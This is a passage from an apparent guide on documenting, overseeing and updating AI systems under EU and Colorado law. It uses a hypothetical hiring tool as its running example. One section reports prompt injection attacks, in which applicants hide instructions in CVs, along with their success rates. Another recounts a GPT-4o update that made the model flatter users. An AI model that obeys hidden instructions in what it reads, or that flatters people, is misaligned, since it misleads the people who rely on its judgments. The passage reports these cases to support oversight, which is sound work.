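Downstream providers need to understand a model to build it into their products and meet their own legal duties, according to the European Commission's *Recital 101*. Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act therefore requires the model developer to give them documentation and keep it up to date. This documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to the protection of trade secrets (European Commission's *Article 53*).

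The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of this documentation, including the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its usage policy and licence, its architecture and size, the inputs it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. A developer could supply every item without giving any test results. The general duty to explain limitations should fill that gap, but it lets the developer decide how much to explain.

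The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has a transparency chapter, separate from the safety chapter that allocates responsibility for risk inside a company. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) commits signatories to recording a standard set of facts about each model, which they may do on the attached Model Documentation Form. Boxes beside each item on the form show who receives it.

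| Information in the form | Companies building on the model | Authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy, and intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware, software and tools needed to integrate the model | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) | A range | AI Office: exact figure; national authorities: a range |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer processed them | Yes | Yes |
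| Subjects, regions and languages the data cover | No | Yes |
| Measures against bias in the data | No | Yes |
| Training methods and the reasons for them | No | Yes |
| Computing power and energy used | No | Yes |

Signatories give downstream providers the part of the documentation meant for them without waiting for a request. Authorities have to make a request through the AI Office, giving a legal basis and a purpose, and may ask only for what they strictly need. Signatories also keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release.

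The vendor of a hiring tool would particularly want the information on languages and bias, which the form reserves for authorities. But if a downstream provider requests further information that it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, a signatory must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The vendor should send specific questions, such as whether the developer has compared the model's judgments of CVs from men and women, and keep the replies, since it is useful to know even that the developer has not tested this.

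The 14-day limit comes from the code, so it does not bind developers that have not signed it. Meta, for example, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Developers that do not sign must still comply with Article 53. Neither the code nor Article 53 entitles the employer to the documentation, because the employer does not build an AI system on the model, so it depends on what the vendor passes on.

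### What a system card tells the builder of a product

Developers of the most capable models also publish system cards, which describe a model, its tests and its known limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, includes results relevant to hiring and medicine.

A hiring company would look for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, as some applicants do in their CVs. The testing company Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks. The estimated chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks were made during coding, tool-use and computer-use tasks and aimed at harms such as data theft, whereas an applicant wants a higher rank. An applicant usually gets only one attempt, but thousands of applicants can copy a text that works. The invented vendor's own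 test, in which its tool caught 94 of 100 CVs with hidden instructions, is better evidence about its product.

A medical company would look at HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The raw score was 68.2, but longer answers have more chances to earn marks, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The average answer had 3,185 characters, so the deduction was about 3.5 points. The score measures how well the model's written answers meet a marking scheme, not the share of patients it is right about, so a company building a triage tool would still need to find out how many urgent patients its tool misses.

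OpenAI corrected the HealthBench figures on 22 September because it had misconfigured the original test. A company that copied the launch figures into its own documents would have passed on wrong numbers, so companies should record the date of the card as well as the model's version.

OpenAI measured factual errors on conversations that users had already flagged as wrong, and it warns in the card that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. It also ran many of the safety tests without the extra safeguards used in its products. These results are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often a finished product will fail.

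Both companies would have to test their own product with its actual prompts and settings, on the people it will affect. They would need to repeat the tests and break down the results by group. They also need to know which model is answering. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the biology safeguards send many flagged queries to a less capable model. In most Claude applications, that model is Opus 5, but customers who connect their own software have to set up the fallback themselves. A medical company could test only Fable 5.2 and then have Opus 5 answer some of its users' questions, so it should test both models and log which one gave each answer.

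According to the same page, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Eligible customers can arrange for zero retention. A company that handles patient records or CVs has to settle which retention terms will apply before it sends any real ones.

### Extra conditions on high-stakes uses

A usage policy binds companies by contract, so it can impose conditions that the law does not. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers businesses that build on its models, customers who buy access through cloud companies, and the end users of the resulting products. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

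The policy lists 11 areas in which a recommendation from the model counts as high-risk. Employment covers screening, ranking, advancing or rejecting candidates, and the medical entry covers diagnosis and treatment. Two conditions apply in every area:

- a qualified person must meaningfully review the recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone relies on it as advice or uses it to carry out a decision;
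- the person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, must be clearly told that AI helped to produce it.

The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one for the work. A qualified nurse or doctor would therefore have to check the recommendation of a nurse's triage tool before a patient acted on it, including at night.

Suppose the invented vendor's model came with this policy. In a round of 4,000 applications, recruiters following the vendor's instructions read 1,100 and reject the other 2,900 largely because of the ranking. If "meaningfully review" means looking at each person, the employer would break the policy 2,900 times. The vendor might argue that a recruiter reviews the ranking as a whole, but that argument is weak when nobody has opened most of the applications. Before building the product, the vendor should get the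 model developer's written answer on whether this counts as meaningful review, since Anthropic reserves the right to suspend or end access if it suspects a violation.

The rules make some sensible exceptions. Nobody has to review a decision to pay an insurance claim or approve care that a clinician has ordered, provided the decision is wholly favourable and the law allows it. There is no such exception for hiring. The rules also do not cover internal summaries and research that are not the final recommendation, so they might not apply to a tool that only summarises CVs, but they do apply to one that ranks candidates.

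Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* applied the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. A vendor selling rankings to employers could have read that as an exemption. The current, stricter policy covers anyone who uses the products for such a recommendation, so a vendor that checked the policy in 2025 should check it again.

### What US federal agencies must ask for

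The US government uses its purchasing power to obtain some of the same documents. On 11 December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

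When agencies invite bids for a language model, they must request four things from the vendor:

- the acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

An agency may ask for more, including the results of bias tests, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and any changes a reseller has made. Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights (the learned parameters). He also accepts that a reseller can supply only what the original developer is willing to share.

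The requirements apply to new solicitations and, where practicable, to existing contracts, but not to national security systems. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory department-wide procurement policy in May. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

An agency only has to obtain enough information to judge a model's truthfulness and neutrality, and a model could satisfy it on both and still be unsafe for sorting benefit claims. The agency may use the documents more widely when comparing bids if it says so in the solicitation. A private employer could copy the four requests into its own tender and also ask for test results for the job it has in mind.

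### How much developers disclose

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the model card, a short document giving a model's intended use, its test data, and its results for different groups and conditions. The paper included example cards for a smile detector and a program that scores comments for toxicity. It did not test whether cards changed anyone's decisions.

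Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About three-quarters of the cards described training, but only about one in six had a section on limitations, and a similar share had one on evaluation, so most lacked information that deployers need. The team also added detailed cards to 42 models, and downloads rose modestly. This suggests that users value documentation, but it does not show that they use models more safely.

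The latest edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored 13 large developers on 100 indicators of public disclosure. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Six developers, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

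The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) rounds the newest figure to 40 and concludes that companies became less transparent. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the test, because the researchers revised the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. The drop in companies' cooperation is clearer evidence, since only 30% of those contacted agreed to prepare a report, down from 74% the year before.

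The index covers only what developers disclose publicly, and they may tell paying customers more. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count and architecture of Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed, but Annex XII entitles a downstream provider in the EU to both, though the code lets the developer give the size as a range. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour such private disclosure. Private disclosure may be enough for a vendor, but it does not help a rejected applicant or an employer still choosing between vendors.

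Documentation is even thinner for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents. Only four had their own system card, 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no third-party testing (AI Agent Index, *Updated 2025 Edition*). Some unreported tests may exist, because companies had four weeks to correct their entries and only 23% had responded by publication (AI Agent Index, *Further Details*). A buyer still cannot assume that a model's card covers an agent built on it, because the agent can send emails or delete files, which the model alone cannot do.

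### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. The developer may never learn who has done so. It cannot recall a copy, correct it remotely or cut off access for a company that breaks the usage policy. If the developer discovers that the model gives lower scores to CVs with career gaps, it can post a warning, but a vendor that uses the model to screen applicants may not read it.

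Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from the documentation duties towards authorities and downstream providers if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. In the United States, M-26-04 does not require agencies to apply its contract terms to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, though agencies should check such models before use.

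Open-weight developers have a good case for lighter duties. Many are universities or small groups that earn nothing from the model, and a duty to answer every downstream company within 14 days could deter them from publishing. A vendor can also examine an open-weight model more closely than one it reaches over the internet. It can keep the version it tested for as long as it likes, so the supplier cannot change or retire that copy.

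The opposing case starts from the fact that nobody can recall the copies. If a developer cannot correct a model later, what it writes before release matters more. Nor do weights reveal which tests the developer ran or what it left out of the training data. The five open-weight developers in the Transparency Index did outscore the eight others, but Alibaba scored 26 and DeepSeek 32, and Meta was also in the bottom half. These are large companies that could afford to write more. Meanwhile, a vendor that builds a hiring tool on an exempt model has all the duties of a high-risk provider and no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. (If it alters the model enough, it may become the model's provider as well.)

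Answering individual requests takes more work as a model becomes popular, so the exemption from that duty is reasonable. But publishing a page of test results and known limits takes the same work however many companies read it, so the EU could require one without burdening small developers much. Until it does, a vendor should treat an open-weight model with no published tests as untested, and include the cost of testing it when comparing its price with a paid model's.

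## Getting deployers to follow the instructions

The invented vendor's guide calls for about 73 hours of reading in each hiring round, but the employer's recruiters usually spend less than three and a half. The employer could file the guide and carry on as before, and a rejected applicant would then be no better off than if the vendor had written nothing. Laws in the EU and Colorado put some pressure on the employer to do the reading, but the employer still has to work the guide's instructions into its recruiters' daily routine.

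### The deployer's duties under Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists what organisations must do when they use a high-risk system. A regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake it for a broad pause.

| Duty | What it means for the invented employer |
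|---|---|
| Use the system according to its instructions | Read the top quarter and the random 100 |
| Assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | Use recruiters who have passed the course, may overrule the tool and have the hours to do so |
| Keep input data relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the deployer controls them | Write an accurate job description and keep scanned CVs out of the ranking |
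| Monitor the system as the instructions direct | Count the qualified people in the random sample |
| Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Export the log after every round |
| Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work | Inform staff who may apply for internal vacancies |
| Tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them | Put a notice in the job advertisement |

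When EU data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment, the employer must also use the vendor's instructions to carry it out. In addition, a public authority may not use a system that is missing from the EU database.

The instructions determine what most of these duties require. Because the vendor wrote "read 1,100 applications", an inspector can check compliance by counting, whereas the employer could hardly have broken an instruction that said only "use the ranking responsibly". An employer should therefore read the instructions before it signs the contract, while it can still refuse the tool or negotiate.

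Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the Dublin office may share the reading among ten people or hire temporary staff. It does not say how much time counts as "necessary support". In *Obligations for deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2026), VDE expected the European Commission to publish guidelines during 2026 on some of the deployer's duties. It would be useful for these to include a minimum standard for time.

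### Colorado's test of human review

Colorado's act sets more detailed requirements for the review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the tool, consider the primary evidence and not default to the tool's output. However, the employer has to give rejected applicants a review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

The Colorado attorney general's August draft implementing rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), added conditions on the reviewer's independence. Where feasible, the reviewer should not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Upper management must not steer the result, and the employer must protect the reviewer from retaliation. An employer that calls a review commercially unreasonable must prove it with specific evidence on matters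 such as cost, the harm to the applicant and whether qualified reviewers are available.

The attorney general revised the draft and adopted rules on 19 November. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, the adopted rules require an employer to confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist in the review.

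The adopted rules also make human involvement matter at an earlier stage, when deciding whether the act covers a tool at all. If a tool produces a rank or score for a person and the employer looks at it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output;
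- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and the expertise to reach a different view.

Decisions that went against the tool's output also count as evidence. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees an AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review, while a manager who simply hires whoever the AI scored highest cannot.

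In the invented case, the employer might rebut the presumption for the 1,100 applicants whose applications recruiters read. It could not do so for the other 2,900, because nobody looked at anything except the tool's result. The US Chamber of Commerce had asked the attorney general to narrow the presumption to the wording of the act (Crenshaw). The presumption is demanding, but only the employer can know how its recruiters reached their decisions, so it makes sense to ask the employer for the records.

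An employer could game a count of disagreements by telling recruiters to overrule the tool a few times in each round. It would be more informative to see how people did at interview when recruiters had invited them against the tool's advice.

Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's rules, by contrast, cover only tools that substantially replace human decisions, so they don't apply if a reviewer can interpret the tool's output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. An employer could meet that test in California and still owe notices in Colorado for the same tool.

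Violations in Colorado carry penalties of up to $20,000 each, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The attorney general cannot currently seek them because a federal court order in x.AI's lawsuit bars enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the judge rules on the company's request for an injunction (Davis Wright Tremaine). On 3 December, Staney reported that the order was still in effect. The ruling could come at any time, and an employer that waits for it would have two weeks to train its recruiters.

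### Giving every instruction an owner, a setting or a check

The employer can start by copying each instruction into a table and deciding how to ensure it is followed. Each instruction needs a named person, a software setting or a later check, and the important ones need all three.

| Instruction | Who answers for it | Setting in the tool | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only trained recruiters may review | Head of recruitment | An account cannot record decisions until its holder passes the course | Compare accounts with training records |
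| If time runs short, finish the random 100 first | Recruiter leading the round | The tool mixes the random 100 into the first 200 applications it shows | Count the applications opened |
| Read the CV before the tool's reasons | Each recruiter | The reasons stay hidden until the recruiter enters a first opinion | Compare first opinions with final decisions |
| Read scanned CVs yourself | Recruitment administrator | Scans go to a separate list | Confirm that each scan has a decision and a name |
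| Pause if you would interview five or more of the random 100 | Any recruiter | The tool keeps count and displays the Pause button at five | Run a drill once a year |

Naming a person for the task means adding it to their job description and giving them time to do it. Staney cites a JobAssist survey of nearly 5,000 workers in which 59% of those using several AI systems said that managing them had become a meaningful part of the job. Only 24% said the work was in their job description or performance goals.

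Training should include cases where the tool is wrong, as the vendor's course does, because recruiters who have only seen it work well have no practice disagreeing with it.

After each round, someone who did not take part should audit a random sample of decisions. If the auditor checks 60 of the 1,100 and finds that recruiters followed the instructions every time, the true rate of departures could still be as high as about 5% (a quick rule is to divide 3 by the sample size). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take a sample of about 300 with no departures.

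The log is an easier way to check how long recruiters spend reading. If it records 18 hours for 1,100 applications, they spent about one minute on each instead of four. But a log cannot show whether a recruiter was paying attention. Airport security managers deal with the same problem by inserting false images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check, and the employer could similarly plant a few strong but badly ranked test CVs.

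Some departures from the instructions are reasonable. If two recruiters fall ill, the head of recruitment may have to cut the reading. The employer should then record the date, the reason, who approved the change and when it ends. It should also send these records to the vendor, who can check whether most customers skip the same step. If they do, the instruction is probably impractical.

### Design first, then guards, then warnings

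Article 9 puts design first, then controls, then information. Safety engineers use a similar order for physical hazards (design, guards, then warnings), which is set out in ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety. A warning works only if somebody reads it, remembers it and acts on it at the right moment, while a design change works even when the user is tired.

For example, a lawn mower manufacturer can warn people to keep their hands away from the blade, but since 1982 US safety rules have also required the blade of a walk-behind mower to stop within three seconds of the user letting go of the handle.

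One hazard of the hiring tool is that recruiters defer to its ranking. The vendor could warn them against this. It could also guard against it by hiding the tool's reasons until recruiters have entered an opinion. Mixing the random 100 with top-quarter applications, without marking which are which, is a stronger safeguard, because recruiters then don't know how the tool ranked each applicant and so cannot defer to it.

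The vendor should turn an instruction into a lock if nobody could have a good reason to break it, and into a default otherwise. Nobody needs to review applications without training, so the vendor can lock untrained users out. It can also block ranking when the software version does not match the instructions. The reading order should be a default, because a recruiter may have to handle one application early, for example if an applicant needs an adjustment for a disability. The tool should log each change to a default so that the auditor can see who made it.

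Software enforcement works badly for a rule that the software cannot measure properly. If the vendor forced each CV to stay open for four minutes, recruiters would open one and answer their email while they waited. It is better to allow four minutes per CV in the staffing plan and check the average. Controls that get in the way of legitimate work also encourage people to share passwords, and then the log no longer shows who made each decision.

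The employer, for example, still has to pass the vendor's warning about receptionists on to the person who writes the vacancies.

### Rite Aid and the vendor that promised nothing

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of its stores between 2012 and 2020 to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged in *Federal Trade Commission v. Rite Aid Corporation* that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers around stores, searched them, accused them in front of their families and called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

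According to the complaint, one vendor's contract said that the vendor made no representations or warranties about the accuracy or reliability of its face recognition. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid still did not test or ask about the accuracy before deployment, and did not track the rate of false matches afterwards. It also used low-quality pictures from security cameras and employees' phones. One person's picture led to more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days, in cities as far apart as New York and Los Angeles. A simple check for impossible journeys would have caught this.

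Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had ended the programme more than three years earlier. It settled, so no court ruled on the facts. The settlement banned the company for five years from using face recognition for security.

The disclaimer may have protected the vendor against a claim from Rite Aid, but it gave store staff no guidance on how to use an alert, and the FTC still faulted Rite Aid. A buyer who reads such a clause should treat the product's accuracy as unknown and either test it or buy a different product.

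### Police who treated a match as proof

Police departments often have a clear written rule that a face match is only a lead and that officers need other evidence before an arrest. For *Arrested by AI*, MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025) of *The Washington Post* examined the detailed records kept by 23 departments. Officers in 15 of them, across 12 states, had arrested people identified by a face match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases, this violated the department's own policy. The reporters counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States.

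One of the people arrested was Christopher Gatlin. The police linked him to an assault in the St. Louis area by running a blurry image through the software. The local policy called such results "nonscientific" and said officers should not use them as the sole basis for a decision. Gatlin spent more than 16 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case.

Requiring a second piece of evidence does not help if that evidence depends on the first. In 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after face recognition software flagged him as a match and the victim picked him out of a photo line-up. *The New York Times* reported that Williams was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles from the crime. Face recognition software is designed to find people who look alike, so a witness who sees a mistaken match in a line-up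 may well choose that person too.

Detroit has turned the warning into a rule that deals with this. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020, the city agreed that officers may not arrest anyone based solely on a face match, or on a line-up that directly follows one. A department could set up its software to block an arrest request until an officer enters independent evidence and a supervisor approves it.

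### Whether people read the documents and catch the errors

No well-known experiment has measured how many of a deployer's staff read the instructions for an AI system. The closest evidence comes from consumer contracts. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required their first-born child as payment. An employer that buys a hiring tool has more reason to read the instructions than a student has to read a free website's terms, but the recruiters who use the tool may not.

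Short warnings get noticed, but with mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people to answer logic questions and make visual estimates, then gave them advice from a language model. They tested three ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer. All three reduced reliance on bad advice, but people also rejected correct advice, so the methods generally did not help them tell good advice from bad.

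There is much more research on whether reviewers catch errors, and several of the experiments involve hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. Without it, or with an unbiased version, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases.

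Professionals may be no better at rejecting discriminatory AI recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 people with experience in recruitment or banking in Italy and Germany for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. The participants were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. One group saw correct LLM advice on six cases, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial is small, but it suggests that employers may not be able to rely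 on a course alone.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people. In the first of three studies, access to an AI assistant raised accuracy by 25 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Payment and feedback improved people's scores in a later study, but wrong answers from the assistant still lowered them.

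In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a data-entry task. Participants who had to correct any error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People sceptical of AI caught more errors. The first finding applies to the one-line reasons that the invented vendor asks for. If recruiters have to write a reason only when they disagree with the tool, agreeing is easier. The employer should require a reason for every decision. At 15 seconds each, this adds about four and a half hours to the round.

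Most of these participants worked on artificial tasks, and nobody would lose a job because of their answers. Recruiters who know the work and have enough time may do better. But errors in real systems are less obvious than planted ones, and reviewers see thousands of correct results between errors. A governance team should assume that human review misses a large share of errors until tests of its own reviewers with planted errors show otherwise.

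### When the overseer takes the blame

If reviewers often miss errors even when they try to catch them, it matters who is held responsible for those errors. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by crumpling in a crash. The operator protects the technology and the company behind it in a similar way, because the blame falls on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over what happened.

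Elish argues that after two accidents, the public looked for a person at the controls to hold responsible, even though control over the outcome was spread across designers, managers and machines. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel showed operators that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but not that the valve was stuck open. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do so. In both cases, people concentrated on human error.

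A few chosen accidents cannot show how often this happens, and operators are sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of drivers. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver deserved some blame, and Elish's argument helps to explain why no one else faced charges.

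Article 26 partly addresses Elish's concern by placing the duties on the deploying organisation rather than the individual overseer, and by requiring the organisation to supply training, authority and support. If the invented employer gives a recruiter three hours to review 1,100 applications, the employer has failed in its duty, whatever the recruiter decided. But an employer can appoint an overseer on paper and claim to have provided support, because the Act does not define "support".

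Colorado comes closer to testing whether the reviewer really had control. Its adopted rules cover the reviewer's time, expertise and authority, and the August draft's protection from retaliation would matter to a junior recruiter who wants to overrule a tool that the head of department bought. But the test also says that a reviewer must not default to the output, so an employer under investigation might accuse a recruiter who approved 200 applications in an hour of breaking the rules. The log would then be evidence against the person with the least say over the workload. To guard against this, the employer should record the hours it allotted for review alongside the decisions.

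Neither law can give recruiters control over what they never see, such as a falling selection rate for women or the 2,900 applications that nobody opens. The employer should put these limits in writing before the first round. Recruiters are responsible for the applications they read, provided they have enough time, and the head of recruitment is responsible for the staffing and for the decision to leave the rest unread.

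## Keeping instructions correct after changes and incidents

The guide to the hypothetical hiring tool describes version 3.2 and the job applications on which the vendor tested it. The guide can become wrong even if every recruiter follows it.

An update is the most obvious reason to revise the instructions, because the guide's error rates and stop conditions may not apply to the new version. The model developer may also replace the language model behind the same interface, which changes the tool without any action by the vendor. Applicants' behavior can change too. If most people start writing their CVs with AI, nearly every application will closely match the job description, and a tool that ranks by closeness to that description will be less able to distinguish between them. An incident may also reveal a weakness that was there from the start.

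A change to a connected system can have the same effect. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one tool scores patients' surgical risk and another uses that score to set its alarms on the ward. The first tool's vendor recalibrates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second tool has not changed, but it now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may miss patients who are getting worse.

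### Two changes that customers noticed

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began reversing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had expected a subtle change, so it did not announce the update, and its release notes gave too little detail. The update reached both free and paid accounts, so people who used ChatGPT at work got the new behaviour without warning.

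Companies that had connected their software to a dated version of GPT-4o could keep the old behaviour, which is a good reason to fix a version. But a fixed version's answers can still get worse if there are faults in how the provider runs the model. This happened to some of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The model's name had not changed, and Anthropic's own tests did not show the decline that customers were reporting. Deployers therefore need to check a model's output as well as its version number.

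### A procedure for changes

The vendor should update the version number whenever it changes anything that can alter a ranking, including the language model, its standing instructions, the default settings and the score needed to enter the top quarter. The guide should carry the same number. The vendor then decides how much testing and notice each change needs.

| Change | Testing | Notice to deployers |
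|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic, such as a moved button | Check that the guide still matches the screen | Release notes |
| Planned, such as the yearly reset of the score | Repeat the release test | 30 days before |
| Material, such as a new language model | Repeat every test, with results by group | 60 days before, with both versions available |
| Urgent repair | Short test first, full test afterwards | Same day |
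| New weakness found, software unchanged | Measure how large it is | As soon as the vendor confirms it |

Suppose the vendor builds version 4.0 on a new language model and runs it on the same 2,000 applications as version 3.2.

| | Version 3.2 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people found | 204 of 220 | 206 of 220 |
| Qualified people with long career gaps found | 35 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Men in the top quarter | 26% | 27% |
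| Women in the top quarter | 24% | 23% |

Version 4.0 meets both release criteria. It misses 6% of qualified applicants, and the ratio between the women's and men's rates is 0.85. A notice promising "improved accuracy" would be true, but the new version misses nine of the 40 qualified people with long gaps, where the old one missed five. That could be chance. If version 4.0 lost five people and gained one, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time even if the versions were equally good. The vendor should test a few hundred more people with long gaps before it releases the update. If it goes ahead sooner, its notice has to tell deployers about the doubt:

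> Version 4.0 will replace version 3.2 on 17 January 2028. It uses a new language model. In our test, it found two more qualified people overall, but only 31 of the 40 with career gaps of more than two years, down from 35. Until we have tested it on more of these applicants, read every application with such a gap yourself. You may stay on version 3.2 until 31 December 2028.

The employer should run both versions on its own labelled applications before it switches, then correct its training, staffing plan and checks to match the new guide. It can also run the same 200 applications through the tool every week. In the vendor's repeat test, seven moved into or out of the top quarter, so if 20 move, something has probably changed, even if the version number is the same.

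A withdrawal notice should name the faulty version, explain how to work without it, and tell deployers what to do about decisions they have already made with it. Vendors can easily overlook those past decisions, but restoring an older version doesn't help applicants the faulty one rejected. The employer needs the log to find these applicants, and the vendor deletes it after 12 months.

### The duty to inform runs both ways

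Article 72 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), give the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. If the Commission publishes them on that date, vendors of hiring tools will have three months to use them before their main duties begin.

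Colorado requires developers to notify deployers of material updates "within a reasonable time". An update is material if the developer knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to affect the tool's intended use, or its output or performance in a way relevant to that use. Material updates can include changes to model parameters, default settings or documentation. The duty also covers changes to a tool's stated limitations, so a newly discovered weakness probably requires a notice even if the software stays the same. A developer may give notice through public release notes, but only if it tells each deployer directly that it has published them. It must keep version identifiers, change logs and notices for at least three years.

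The act does not define a reasonable time or require notice before the change. An employer that wants 60 days to test a new version has to put that in the contract. The vendor needs a similar promise from its model developer. Article 25(4) of the AI Act helps the vendor get one, because it requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt.

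Article 26(5) of the AI Act places duties on the deployer:

- It passes relevant information from its monitoring to the developer.
- If it has reason to think that using the system according to the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it suspends use. It also informs the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.
- If it identifies a serious incident, it immediately informs the developer first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

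If an employer's own checks suggest that the instructions are wrong, it must suspend use of the tool without waiting for proof. It cannot defend continued use by showing that it followed the instructions. If it cannot reach the developer after a serious incident, it takes on the reporting duties in Article 73.

Colorado's act does not require a deployer to suspend a tool it has doubts about or to report faults to the developer, so a vendor that wants to hear about faults from its Denver customers also has to rely on the contract.

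### Reporting a serious incident

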